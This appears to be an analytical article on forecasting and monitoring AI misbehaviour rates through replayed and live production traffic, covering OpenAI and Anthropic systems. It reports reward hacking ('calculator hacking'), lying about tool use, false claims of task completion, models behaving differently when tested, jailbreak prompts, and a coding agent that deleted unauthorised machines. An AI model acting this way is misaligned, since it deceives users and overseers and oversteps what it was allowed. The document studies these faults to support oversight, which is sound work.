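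Readers can't tell from the older models' scores whether GPT-5.5 or the test changed. In July OpenAI merged its harassment set into the hate set, yet GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have exactly the same hate scores in both cards, so OpenAI probably carried those scores over without rerunning the tests. It could have resolved the question by rerunning the older models with the new graders.

The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison in favor of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, which other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI expected. Some of Astra's advantage may come from the prompts not having been selected to defeat it. Astra might also have learned these attacks in training, so OpenAI guarded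 against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that had not contributed to the training data.

### Regenerating recent conversations

The second form of replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, uses a random sample of what people have recently asked, so it can estimate a rate. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an earlier version in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. They introduced the first versions of the deception categories and found that replay could predict very large increases. The full procedure, which Williams and colleagues describe in the June 2026 paper, has five steps.

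1. Sample prefixes. The team draws user messages at random from the recent traffic of the model in service. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate one response. The candidate model answers the last message, in an environment made to resemble the live service. Preliminary experiments with several further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.
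3. Audit. An automated search looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team is not already tracking.
4. Freeze the forecasts. The team adds any new fault to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each category and grades the responses. The share flagged is the forecast.
5. Measure again. After the release, the team runs the same graders on live traffic. It checks whether the audit missed a new fault, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

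Suppose someone discussing a lease with GPT-5.2 asked for the total rent over 30 months. The team deletes GPT-5.2's answer and has GPT-5.4 write another. If GPT-5.4 does the multiplication in its browser tool but behaves as if it had searched the web, the grader counts this as calculator hacking, even if GPT-5.2 had answered properly.

The provider can also send the same prefixes to the old model and the new one. Any difference in their rates, beyond chance, then comes from the models, not the users. Replay can't include kinds of conversation that nobody has had yet, such as those a new product will bring. It also misses very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and keeps targeted tests for rare but severe harms.

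### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series reasoning models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contributed about 200,000 each, from August 2025 to January 2026, and GPT-5.4 contributed about 700,000 from March. GPT-5 had no predecessor in the study, so the study forecast rates only for the other three releases, in 20 categories each, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and realised rates. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective.

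OpenAI reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that. The table gives six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the worst.

| Fault (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
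| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the replay forecast was within 5% of the result. For calculator hacking, the replay predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mostly to differences between the replay software and the live service.

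Across all 60 pairs, forecast and realised rates correlated at r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults, such as fabricated facts, are always far more common than others, such as extremist content. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

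In the best-known comparison, Williams and colleagues tested how well replay predicted whether live rates would rise or fall, compared with the difficult prompts in the Production Benchmarks, which cover only the disallowed-content categories. In the 13 cases where a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, replay was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

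Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were for extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. A test that has become too easy has a real weakness, but here the same weakness was counted three times. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

Selecting the cases by how much the live rate changed is also a problem, because nobody knows that before a release. A provider has only a forecast, and needs to know how often a predicted large change comes true. By the paper's rounded figures, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and in seven of those the live rate did change that much in the predicted direction. The GPT-5.2 forecasts were the worst in this respect. Replay predicted large falls in violent wrongdoing, self-harm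 and graphic violence. Violent wrongdoing instead rose by about a quarter and the other two hardly moved, so a provider that relied on these forecasts would have been wrongly reassured.

### The preregistered tests

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rule before they looked at the live data. Their main hypothesis was that replay would beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, and their second was that replay would beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts.

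They scored each forecast by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the predicted share of faulty responses and K is the number actually flagged among N. A lower score is better, and on average the true rate scores best. For each category they subtracted the baseline's score from replay's, then averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to replay as the real one.

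Replay's forecasts were no better overall than the old rates. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common faults have a large influence on this score, and replay's forecast for fabricated facts was bad enough to account for the whole deficit. Leaving that category out would put replay ahead, but the team could have found a reason to leave out almost any category after seeing the results. Replay's gain from the category for lying about tools was nearly as large as its loss from fabricated facts.

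In the paper, replay had a smaller error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of those 11 categories. The result still fits a sensible explanation, that replay has errors of its own and is worth using only when the real change is larger than those errors.

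Replay scored better than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but that baseline was rather weak. The team converted test scores into live rates by fitting a two-parameter line to just three earlier models, separately for each category. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

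The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and filed new ones on 20 April, after improving the replay software. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April. They then found an error in the difficult-prompt estimates and the wrongly copied GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, both of which had favoured replay.

| Forecasts | Replay against old rates | Replay against difficult prompts |
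|---|---|---|
| First version, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| New version, 20 April, before anyone saw the results | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| New version, with corrections made after seeing the results | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The paper describes the 6 March forecasts as made before the release, although the GPT-5.4 system card is dated 5 March. A difference in time zones might explain this. With those forecasts, replay had no significant advantage over either baseline. The April forecasts were still made without knowledge of the outcome, so they could not have been tuned to fit it, but they came from software that did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against the difficult prompts should not be called confirmatory.

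Public accounts left out most of this. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the April revision, and it compares replay with the old rates only for the categories that changed a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that replay got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests, but does not mention the old rates. Anyone deciding whether to build such a system should care most about how replay compares with last month's rates, because the provider already has those rates.

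### Finding calculator hacking

The strongest reason to replay recorded conversations is that replay can reveal a new kind of fault, even if its forecasts are no better than last month's figures. Past rates can't warn of a fault that has never occurred, and a forecast only covers faults that already have a category. The evidence that replay can find new faults comes from a single fault.

OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what the developer wanted. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that pretending to search may have let the model skip citing sources. Calculator hacking is the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic from the four deployments.

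OpenAI was not tracking calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.1. The team later simulated that release from GPT-5 conversations, ran its automated audit on the responses, and concluded that the audit would have found the fault before release. The announcement makes a stronger claim in one place, that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but elsewhere it uses the same conditional wording as the paper.

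The conversations came from GPT-5 users, before the fault had appeared, but replaying them still triggered it in GPT-5.1. Ordinary requests can therefore expose a new fault that nobody has thought to write a test for.

It is much weaker evidence about how many new faults the audit would catch, because this fault was common and the team already knew about it when they ran the test. Nobody can calculate a success rate, because a fault that both the audit and OpenAI's staff missed would not appear in the record.

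An inaccurate replay can hide a new fault as well as give the wrong rate for a known one. The team assumes that its audit will detect a new fault once there are ten cases. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the team would have needed to regenerate nearly 600,000 responses to expect ten cases at the replayed rate of 1.7 per 100,000. A replay of 200,000 would have produced three or four. In live traffic, where the rate was 35.2 per 100,000, the team could expect ten cases in about 28,000 responses.

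### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has included replay forecasts in the safety reports for several releases, starting with a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card that it used mainly to check for serious regressions. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. OpenAI expected live violation rates to be lower than its estimates because other safeguards would stop some bad responses, but Williams and colleagues later measured a higher live rate of 63.4 per 100,000.

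The GPT-5.5 card used replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. The replay also pointed to an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that this came partly from the software that removes personal details from conversations before replay.

In July the harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, about a sixth of the April figure. Most of this drop must have come from a change in the measurement. The July card compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, and harassment is not among the categories with a significant change, so GPT-5.5 must have had a similarly low rate when OpenAI measured it again.

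OpenAI confirms that it had changed the replay software so much that checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against what happened was infeasible, and says it will prioritize such checks in future cards. This is a serious gap, because the main advantage of a numerical forecast is that people can check it later. As of July, GPT-5.4 was the only release whose forecasts had a published score.

The July card reports changes better than the earlier ones. It forecasts the difference between two models under the same software, so an error affecting both largely cancels out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicts 40% more disallowed sexual content, roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI accepted the increase in sexual content because the rate remained low, at about 70 per 100,000.

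It used a significance level of 10% and did not correct for the number of tests. With about 20 categories, as in the June paper, chance could produce two such findings, so one or two of these four changes may not be real. The audit found no new kind of fault, and the replay produced no calculator hacking. The GPT-5.4 forecast for calculator hacking was far off, so live traffic would be much better for confirming that the fault has gone.

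### Replaying coding agents

A chat response is easy to regenerate because it depends mostly on the conversation. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other computers, sometimes hundreds of times, and those files have changed by the time of the replay. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would also risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

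Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator writes the output it would probably have produced. The simulator can consult the original session, so a repeated command gets its original result, including any failure. It can also actually run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it has a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to network services.

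The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent. Another model was shown the real ending of each session beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI uses these replays to look for behaviour more dangerous than what it tracks in ChatGPT. A monitor rates each ending from 0 to 4, where level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. In April, OpenAI found level 3 behaviour in 0.01% of replays for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In July, it found the behaviour more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The simulated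 endings were somewhat less convincing in July, when the judge chose them in 42% of comparisons, but that judge was a newer model and may have been better at detecting simulations.

Once OpenAI's employees were using GPT-5.6 Sol, live monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude" to those in the July replay, although OpenAI doesn't publish the live rates. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files, possibly including unsaved work.

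## Live capture of production traffic

Live capture uses the responses that users received, so its results include the effects of the live servers, settings and tools, and don't depend on how well a test environment imitates the live service. However, the provider doesn't choose the requests, so a measured rate can rise because users have started asking for different things. To find out why a rate changed, the provider needs a record of the conditions under which the system produced each response.

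### What to record

The table lists the main fields in a useful log and, for each, a fault that it would help to trace.

| Field | Fault it helps to trace |
|---|---|
| Prompt as the model received it, with earlier turns and memory | Software that deletes part of the conversation |
| Response and chain of thought | Fabricated facts |
| Tool calls and their results | Calculator hacking |
| Exact model version | An update released under an unchanged name |
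| System prompt version | A harmful new instruction |
| Settings in force, such as reasoning effort | A lowered default |
| Version of the user's software, and any experiments running | A bug that only some versions have |
| Server group, chip type and cloud service | Misrouted requests |
| Time, and time since the user's last message | A bug that begins after a long break |

The labels should describe what happened to a request, which can differ from what the engineers intended. If the log stores only the server group a request was supposed to reach, a misrouted request will look normal. If it records the effort setting as "default", a change to the default will not show up. In Claude Code's idle-session bug, a log of the visible conversation would have looked complete, because the bug removed reasoning only from what the model received.

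Engineers can sometimes use labels on captured requests to find a fault before anyone grades a response. During Anthropic's routing fault of 2025, they could in principle have tracked how many ordinary requests reached servers meant for very long prompts. The number should have been close to zero, but it would have been 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from the first day.

Route labels also let the provider monitor a group of servers separately. Suppose 800 of 100,000 graded responses come from the wrong servers, where 3% of responses contain an error instead of the usual 1%. Those servers would produce 24 errors instead of the expected 8, but the total across all servers would rise by only half a standard error. Totals are also little help to a particular customer. A notice on OpenAI's November 2026 status page *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges* says that its availability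 figures combine all subscription tiers, models and error types, so a customer's own experience may differ.

Even complete labels can't separate the effects of changes that always occur together. Anthropic added its brevity instruction to Claude Code on the day it released Opus 4.7, so the logs contain no Opus 4.7 traffic from before the instruction. Opus 4.6 was already in service, so its traffic can be compared before and after, but even there Anthropic attributes the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes". Releasing one change at a time, or applying each to a random share of the traffic, would make the log much easier to interpret.

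A program can count tool calls, so they can reveal a change in behaviour without a grader. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms closely match Anthropic's account of the faults, though that account doesn't confirm everything she claimed. The session files aren't a random sample of users, so the audit is better evidence that behaviour changed in those sessions than of how many people the change affected.

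### When to grade, and how much

A grader can label each response within seconds or grade the day's responses overnight. Moderation requires immediate labels, but tracking a misbehaviour rate usually doesn't. The CUSUM in the earlier example takes just under four days to detect a doubling of that rate, and overnight grading adds at most one more day.

Waiting to grade a response has a large advantage, because the grader can read what happened next. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The user then reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the code could easily have passed the answer.

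Grading can also come too late to serve as an alarm. Williams and colleagues extracted their live GPT-5.4 results only after a two-week measurement window closed. This was fine for checking forecasts, but a fault that began on the first day would have affected users for at least two weeks before appearing in the results.

Immediate checks work best for faults that a simple program can recognise, such as the stray Thai characters that appeared in responses in 2025. Checking every response for them takes almost no computation. Running Anthropic's deployment test for these characters on live traffic too would catch corruption that begins after deployment.

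The provider can usually estimate a rate from a sample, because the precision depends on how many responses it grades and hardly at all on what share of the traffic they represent. Grading every response is more useful for finding individual cases. On a service with 10 million responses a day, a fault that occurs once in a million responses will happen ten times a day, but a 1% sample will contain one case every ten days on average. Grading every response could find all ten each day, but a grader with 99.99% specificity would also flag about 1,000 harmless responses, and somebody would have to separate the real faults from them.

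### Complaints and ratings

The number of complaints depends on how many people encounter a fault and how many of them report it. If 1 in 200 affected users normally complains, and a popular post about the fault raises that to 1 in 100, complaints will double even though the fault is no more common. Ratings have the same weakness, and users also give high ratings to answers they like for bad reasons.

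Labels make complaints more informative. People using two server groups on the same day are probably about equally willing to complain, so a complaint rate three times higher in one group is good evidence of a fault there, even though neither rate measures how common the fault is. The software can attach labels only to complaints submitted through the product. These complaints also make faults easier to diagnose, because Anthropic's privacy controls restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

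A provider can use signs of user dissatisfaction to create repeatable tests. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript, which makes audio and video editing software, built tests from real user projects. The tests take less than six hours for each model change and measure quality, cost, speed and errors. The team later used signs of user dissatisfaction to guide further development.

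### Finding faults through users' mood

Most unhappy users never file a report, but their messages may still show their frustration. Sheahan describes how OpenAI uses a language model, called an AI judge, to look for this frustration in past conversations, again only from users who allow such use of their data. The judge first looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and supports its diagnosis with quotations. Finally, AI models group the diagnoses into common themes.

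Sheahan found that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Reviewing these conversations is therefore a fairly modest improvement over reading conversations at random. If sentiment worsened in 5% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would make up only about 10% of conversations with violations. Sheahan gives neither the share of conversations with worsening sentiment nor the violation rates behind the comparison. The finding may also partly reflect bias in the AI judge, which may look harder for a fault when the user is angry.

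The main advantage of live capture is that it can reveal faults nobody specified in advance. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to do more, eight times in a row. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a grader judging single responses could miss the pattern. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

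Some discoveries depended on luck. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages begging someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge treated the distress in those messages as a sign that the user might be upset, so it examined a conversation it might otherwise have skipped.

The groups of diagnoses matched what people already knew about OpenAI's models. GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. This suggests that the judges respond to real differences, but it doesn't show how many unknown faults they would find. Sheahan also tested the judges on a mix of live conversations and ones written by human testers. As a judge, GPT-5 detected faults better than the older reasoning models o3 and o1. The test set had a higher share of faulty conversations than real traffic, so the judges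 would raise more false alarms per real fault in live use.

User sentiment is least useful for detecting faults that users enjoy or don't notice, such as flattery and calculator hacking. Sheahan reports that judges found some faults that users apparently didn't notice, but the search began with conversations where sentiment had worsened. OpenAI doesn't use sentiment as a training target, which is sensible after the trouble thumbs-up ratings caused in 2025.

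Clustering produces candidates for new categories, but the size of a group doesn't show how often the misbehaviour occurs, because the search favoured unhappy users. To measure that rate, the provider has to define each promising category and run a grader on a random sample. Clustering can also start from whole conversations, as Anthropic's Clio system does to study how people use Claude.

### Staged releases and A/B tests

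In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a small part of its traffic, often called a canary group, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, it assigns users at random to the old or new version. Both versions then serve the same kinds of users on the same days, so a holiday or a news event affects both, and the difference between their rates mostly reflects the versions. A staged release gives as fair a comparison only if the first group is chosen at random, because employees and enthusiastic volunteers may use the product very differently from everyone else.

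Rare faults take longer to detect when a new version serves only a small share of traffic. Suppose the service produces a million eligible responses a day and the new version serves 1% of them, or 10,000. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 faults per 100,000 against a well-known baseline requires 62,000 responses, which would take about six days to collect. Detecting a doubling in unsafe self-harm answers from 3.7 per 100,000 would take about a month. A two-day trial can reveal crashes and common faults, but it is far too short to detect either increase.

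The calculation also assumes that the responses are independent. If each user contributes m responses whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which lengthens the test from six days to nine. Assigning each request separately would spread the new version across more users, but one version's answers would then become part of the other version's prompts. Assigning whole users is usually better, even though the test takes longer.

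Even with random assignment, the two groups' conversations can diverge after the first answer. If the new version is friendlier, people may talk to it longer, and longer conversations may contain more faults. A provider can check for this by comparing only first answers, or by measuring the share of users who encounter a fault.

An A/B test measures only the effects of what differs between the groups, so it can miss a fault that both versions share, such as a load balancer that sends requests to the wrong servers. A shadow test instead sends copies of live requests to the new version while users see only the old version's answers. It compares the versions on identical requests, but it can't show how users would react to the new one.

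To measure slow effects such as emotional reliance, the provider can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several weeks after the full release. This continues the same-day comparison, but those users go without any improvements in the meantime.

### When the traffic changes but the model does not

The overall misbehaviour rate is an average over different kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is:

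R = Σ w_g × r_g,

where w_g is the share of traffic in group g and r_g is the rate in that group. If 90% of requests have a fault rate of 10 per 100,000 and the other 10% have a rate of 200, the total is 9 + 20 = 29. If the second group grows to 20% of traffic, the total becomes 8 + 40 = 48. The measured rate has risen by two-thirds, although the model treats each kind of request exactly as before.

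Williams and colleagues list several reasons traffic changes, including new applications, new third-party tools, world events and the time of year. A change in privacy rules can also alter which conversations the provider may sample, so the recorded traffic can change even when people use the model in the same way.

The provider can divide a change in the total into a traffic part and a behaviour part:

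R₁ − R₀ = Σ (w₁ − w₀)(r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀)(w₀ + w₁)/2.

Both sums are over all groups. The first is the traffic part and the second is the behaviour part. In this example, the high-risk group's share doubles while the model gets better at handling that group.

| Group | Share before | Share after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 90% | 80% | 10 | 10 |
| High-risk requests | 10% | 20% | 200 | 150 |
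| All requests | 100% | 100% | 29 | 38 |

The total rises by 9 per 100,000. The change in traffic adds 16.5 and the change in the model's behaviour subtracts 7.5, so a manager who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse. The provider can also apply the original traffic shares to the new rates, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 150 = 24, down from 29. It should still keep charting the ordinary total, because users did meet more faults per response.

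The behaviour part needs its own margin of error. With 150,000 graded responses a week, the high-risk group would contain about 30 flagged responses before the change and 45 after. The apparent fall from 200 to 150 would be only 1.2 times its standard error, so the provider would need several more weeks of data before concluding that the model had improved.

The decomposition also depends on how finely the provider divides the traffic. Suppose the high-risk group is "health", where 90% of requests are general questions with a fault rate of 100, and the other 10% are requests from people in crisis, which have a fault rate of 1,100. The group's rate is 200. If crisis requests grow to 20% of the group, its rate rises to 300, and the formula attributes the whole rise to a change in the model's behaviour, although the model hasn't changed. Finer groups would correct this, but each would contain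 fewer responses and give a noisier rate.

The provider should also assign requests to groups based on the user's messages, not the response being graded. Otherwise, if a model starts treating ordinary sadness as a crisis, its answers could move those requests into the crisis group. Some of this problem remains even then, because the model's earlier answers in a conversation influence what the user asks next.

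### Detecting a change in incoming text

Defining groups by hand works only for changes that somebody expects. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, group requests automatically. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm divides the baseline texts into groups, and each new text joins the group whose centre is nearest. The monitor then compares the baseline shares P with the current shares Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

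JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M), summed over the groups. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no groups in common.

The divergence measures how much the traffic has changed, but not how much the change affects the fault rate. In the earlier example, where the high-risk group grew from 10% to 20% and the fault rate rose by two-thirds, the divergence is only 0.014. A large shift between two equally safe topics could produce a much higher value without changing the fault rate. A provider that has both the clusters and graded responses can use the clusters as groups in the decomposition to estimate how a shift affects the fault rate.

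Gupta and colleagues tested six ways of producing embeddings on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. Word2Vec, an older word-based method, was generally poor at detecting shifts, while a sentence encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well. Using more than about ten clusters added little sensitivity on these data sets, one of which had only five broad topics, but a general chatbot probably needs many more to detect a shift in a small, risky cluster. The method also assigns every new text to an existing cluster, so the monitor can miss a completely new kind of request unless it also checks how far texts lie from the nearest cluster centre.

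Several members of the team worked for Fiddler, a company that sells the monitoring system, but their account of using it on a real service is informative. They built a baseline from 500,000 search queries on an online design platform and compared 1.3 million later queries with it, day by day. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English. The cause was a change that week in how the platform's data pipeline handled such queries, rather than a change in users' behavior. The people using the monitor found this only because they could inspect the cluster.

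### Running old prompts through today's system

A provider can avoid the problem of coarse groups by sending a random sample of old prompts through today's live system and grading the new answers. Suppose the baseline rate was 29 faults per 100,000 and today's traffic gives 48. If the old prompts still give 29, the whole rise comes from the change in requests. If they give 35, the system accounts for 6 of the 19 extra faults per 100,000, and the change in requests accounts for the other 13.

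Williams and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure the effect of the conversations' source. They used the same replay software to test GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's users and on conversations from its own users. The largest difference in any category's rate between the two sets was a factor of about 2.5. Part of that difference could come from the earlier assistant answers in the conversations, which different models had written.

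This test needs many prompts when the fault is rare and far fewer when it is common. Distinguishing a fault rate of 29 per 100,000 from one of 48 per 100,000, with the same error rates as in the earlier examples, takes about 215,000 responses in each sample. The provider should also remove prompts whose correct answer has changed, such as questions about the latest news.

Test requests, like any repeated prompts, have to pass through the same servers and product software as real requests. If 0.8% of live requests go to the wrong servers, about eight of every thousand test requests should go there too. The provider needs route labels to identify them.

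In September 2025, Anthropic promised to run continuous quality tests on its production systems. When users complained about Claude Code the following spring, the company could immediately confirm that its API and serving software were unaffected, which suggests that it had some suitable check by then. Its account does not describe that check or give any results over time. Anthropic also says that the Claude Code team began with feedback from employees and outside users, then added tests for concision and file edits, and later for over-engineering. The team uses these tests alongside production monitoring and A/B tests.

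OpenAI published live misbehaviour rates in June 2026, but they only cover the period up to March. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* gives more detail about a continuous process, which monitors speed and availability rather than misbehaviour. When an alert fires, an AI agent finds when the slowdown began, identifies the affected requests and checks whether a deployment or a change of settings could explain it. The agent then proposes a fix for an engineer to review, and after deployment another agent checks whether performance has returned to its baseline. In just over three months, OpenAI tracked more than 1,700 investigations this way and found the cause in over 600.

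The same steps would suit an investigation of misbehaviour, and each depends on the time, version and route labels in the log. OpenAI tested its agents' instructions on past slowdowns, and a provider could test a behavioural investigation on the logs of an old fault. Misbehaviour would still be harder to investigate than slowdowns, because software can time every response exactly, while a grader makes mistakes and a rare fault may leave only a few dozen examples.

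## Why replayed and live results differ

When OpenAI replayed recorded conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, calculator hacking appeared in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. In live traffic the rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues used the same grader for both measurements, so most of the gap must come from the responses themselves.

Replayed responses can differ from live ones because the replay software may work differently from the live service. The recorded conversations are also older than the ones the new model will receive, and no user replies to a replayed answer. Tools such as web search return different results on different days. A replay of limited size may miss a rare fault, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users.

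### Separating the software from the conversations

Once GPT-5.4 was in service, Williams and colleagues could replay it on its own users' conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the fault rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers conversations from its own users, and r_live for the rate in live traffic. They make three comparisons:

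- Environment error compares r(5.4 → 5.4) with r_live. The model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay software.
- Prefix error compares r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4). The model and the software are the same, so the difference comes from the older conversations.
- Full forecast error compares r(5.4 → 5.2) with r_live. This is the error a provider faces in practice, because GPT-5.4 has no conversations of its own before its release.

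The three are linked by

r_live / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r_live / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

If both errors push the forecast in the same direction, their effects multiply. If they push in opposite directions, they partly cancel, so a forecast can look accurate despite two large errors.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is the most that the older conversations can explain. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking miss.

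The paper shows GPT-5.4's replay on its own conversations only in charts. For earlier models, one table seems to list replayed rates on both the previous model's conversations and the model's own, so readers can calculate the errors. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Fault and model | Replay, previous model's conversations | Replay, own conversations | Live | Prefix error | Environment error | Full error |
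|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 70.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

The software reproduced GPT-5.1's rate of hate almost exactly, and all of the error came from using older conversations. For harassment, nearly all of the error came from the software. In the third row, the two errors partly cancelled each other out.

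The violent wrongdoing forecast for GPT-5.2 was one of the worst in the study, but the software seems to have caused very little of the error. Williams and colleagues conclude from GPT-5.4 that many of the largest errors are engineering problems that they can probably fix, but the GPT-5.2 figures suggest that this won't always be true. These figures are not conclusive, because OpenAI may have run the two replays with different versions of its software, in which case the calculation would wrongly count the effect of the new version as prefix error.

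### Differences in the replay software

Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated the replayed answers with different software from the software that serves live traffic. They have since fixed this, but they don't say which difference suppressed calculator hacking. The fault may depend on small details of the harness. The model has to decide to open a browser for a piece of arithmetic, and a slightly different description of the tool could change that decision. Faults that involve tools can't all be this sensitive, though, since the forecast for lying about tools was within 5% of the live rate.

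Environment error was still substantial after the repairs. In July, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some errors could be due to chance, but several were too large for that.

This measure divides the larger rate by the smaller, so it can never fall below 1, and chance differences between the samples push it above 1 even when the replay is perfect. If a fault appears about five times in each sample, chance alone typically produces an error of around 1.5. If it appears about 200 times, the typical chance error is only 1.07. An error of 1.5 is therefore a real problem for a common fault but may be due to chance for a rare one.

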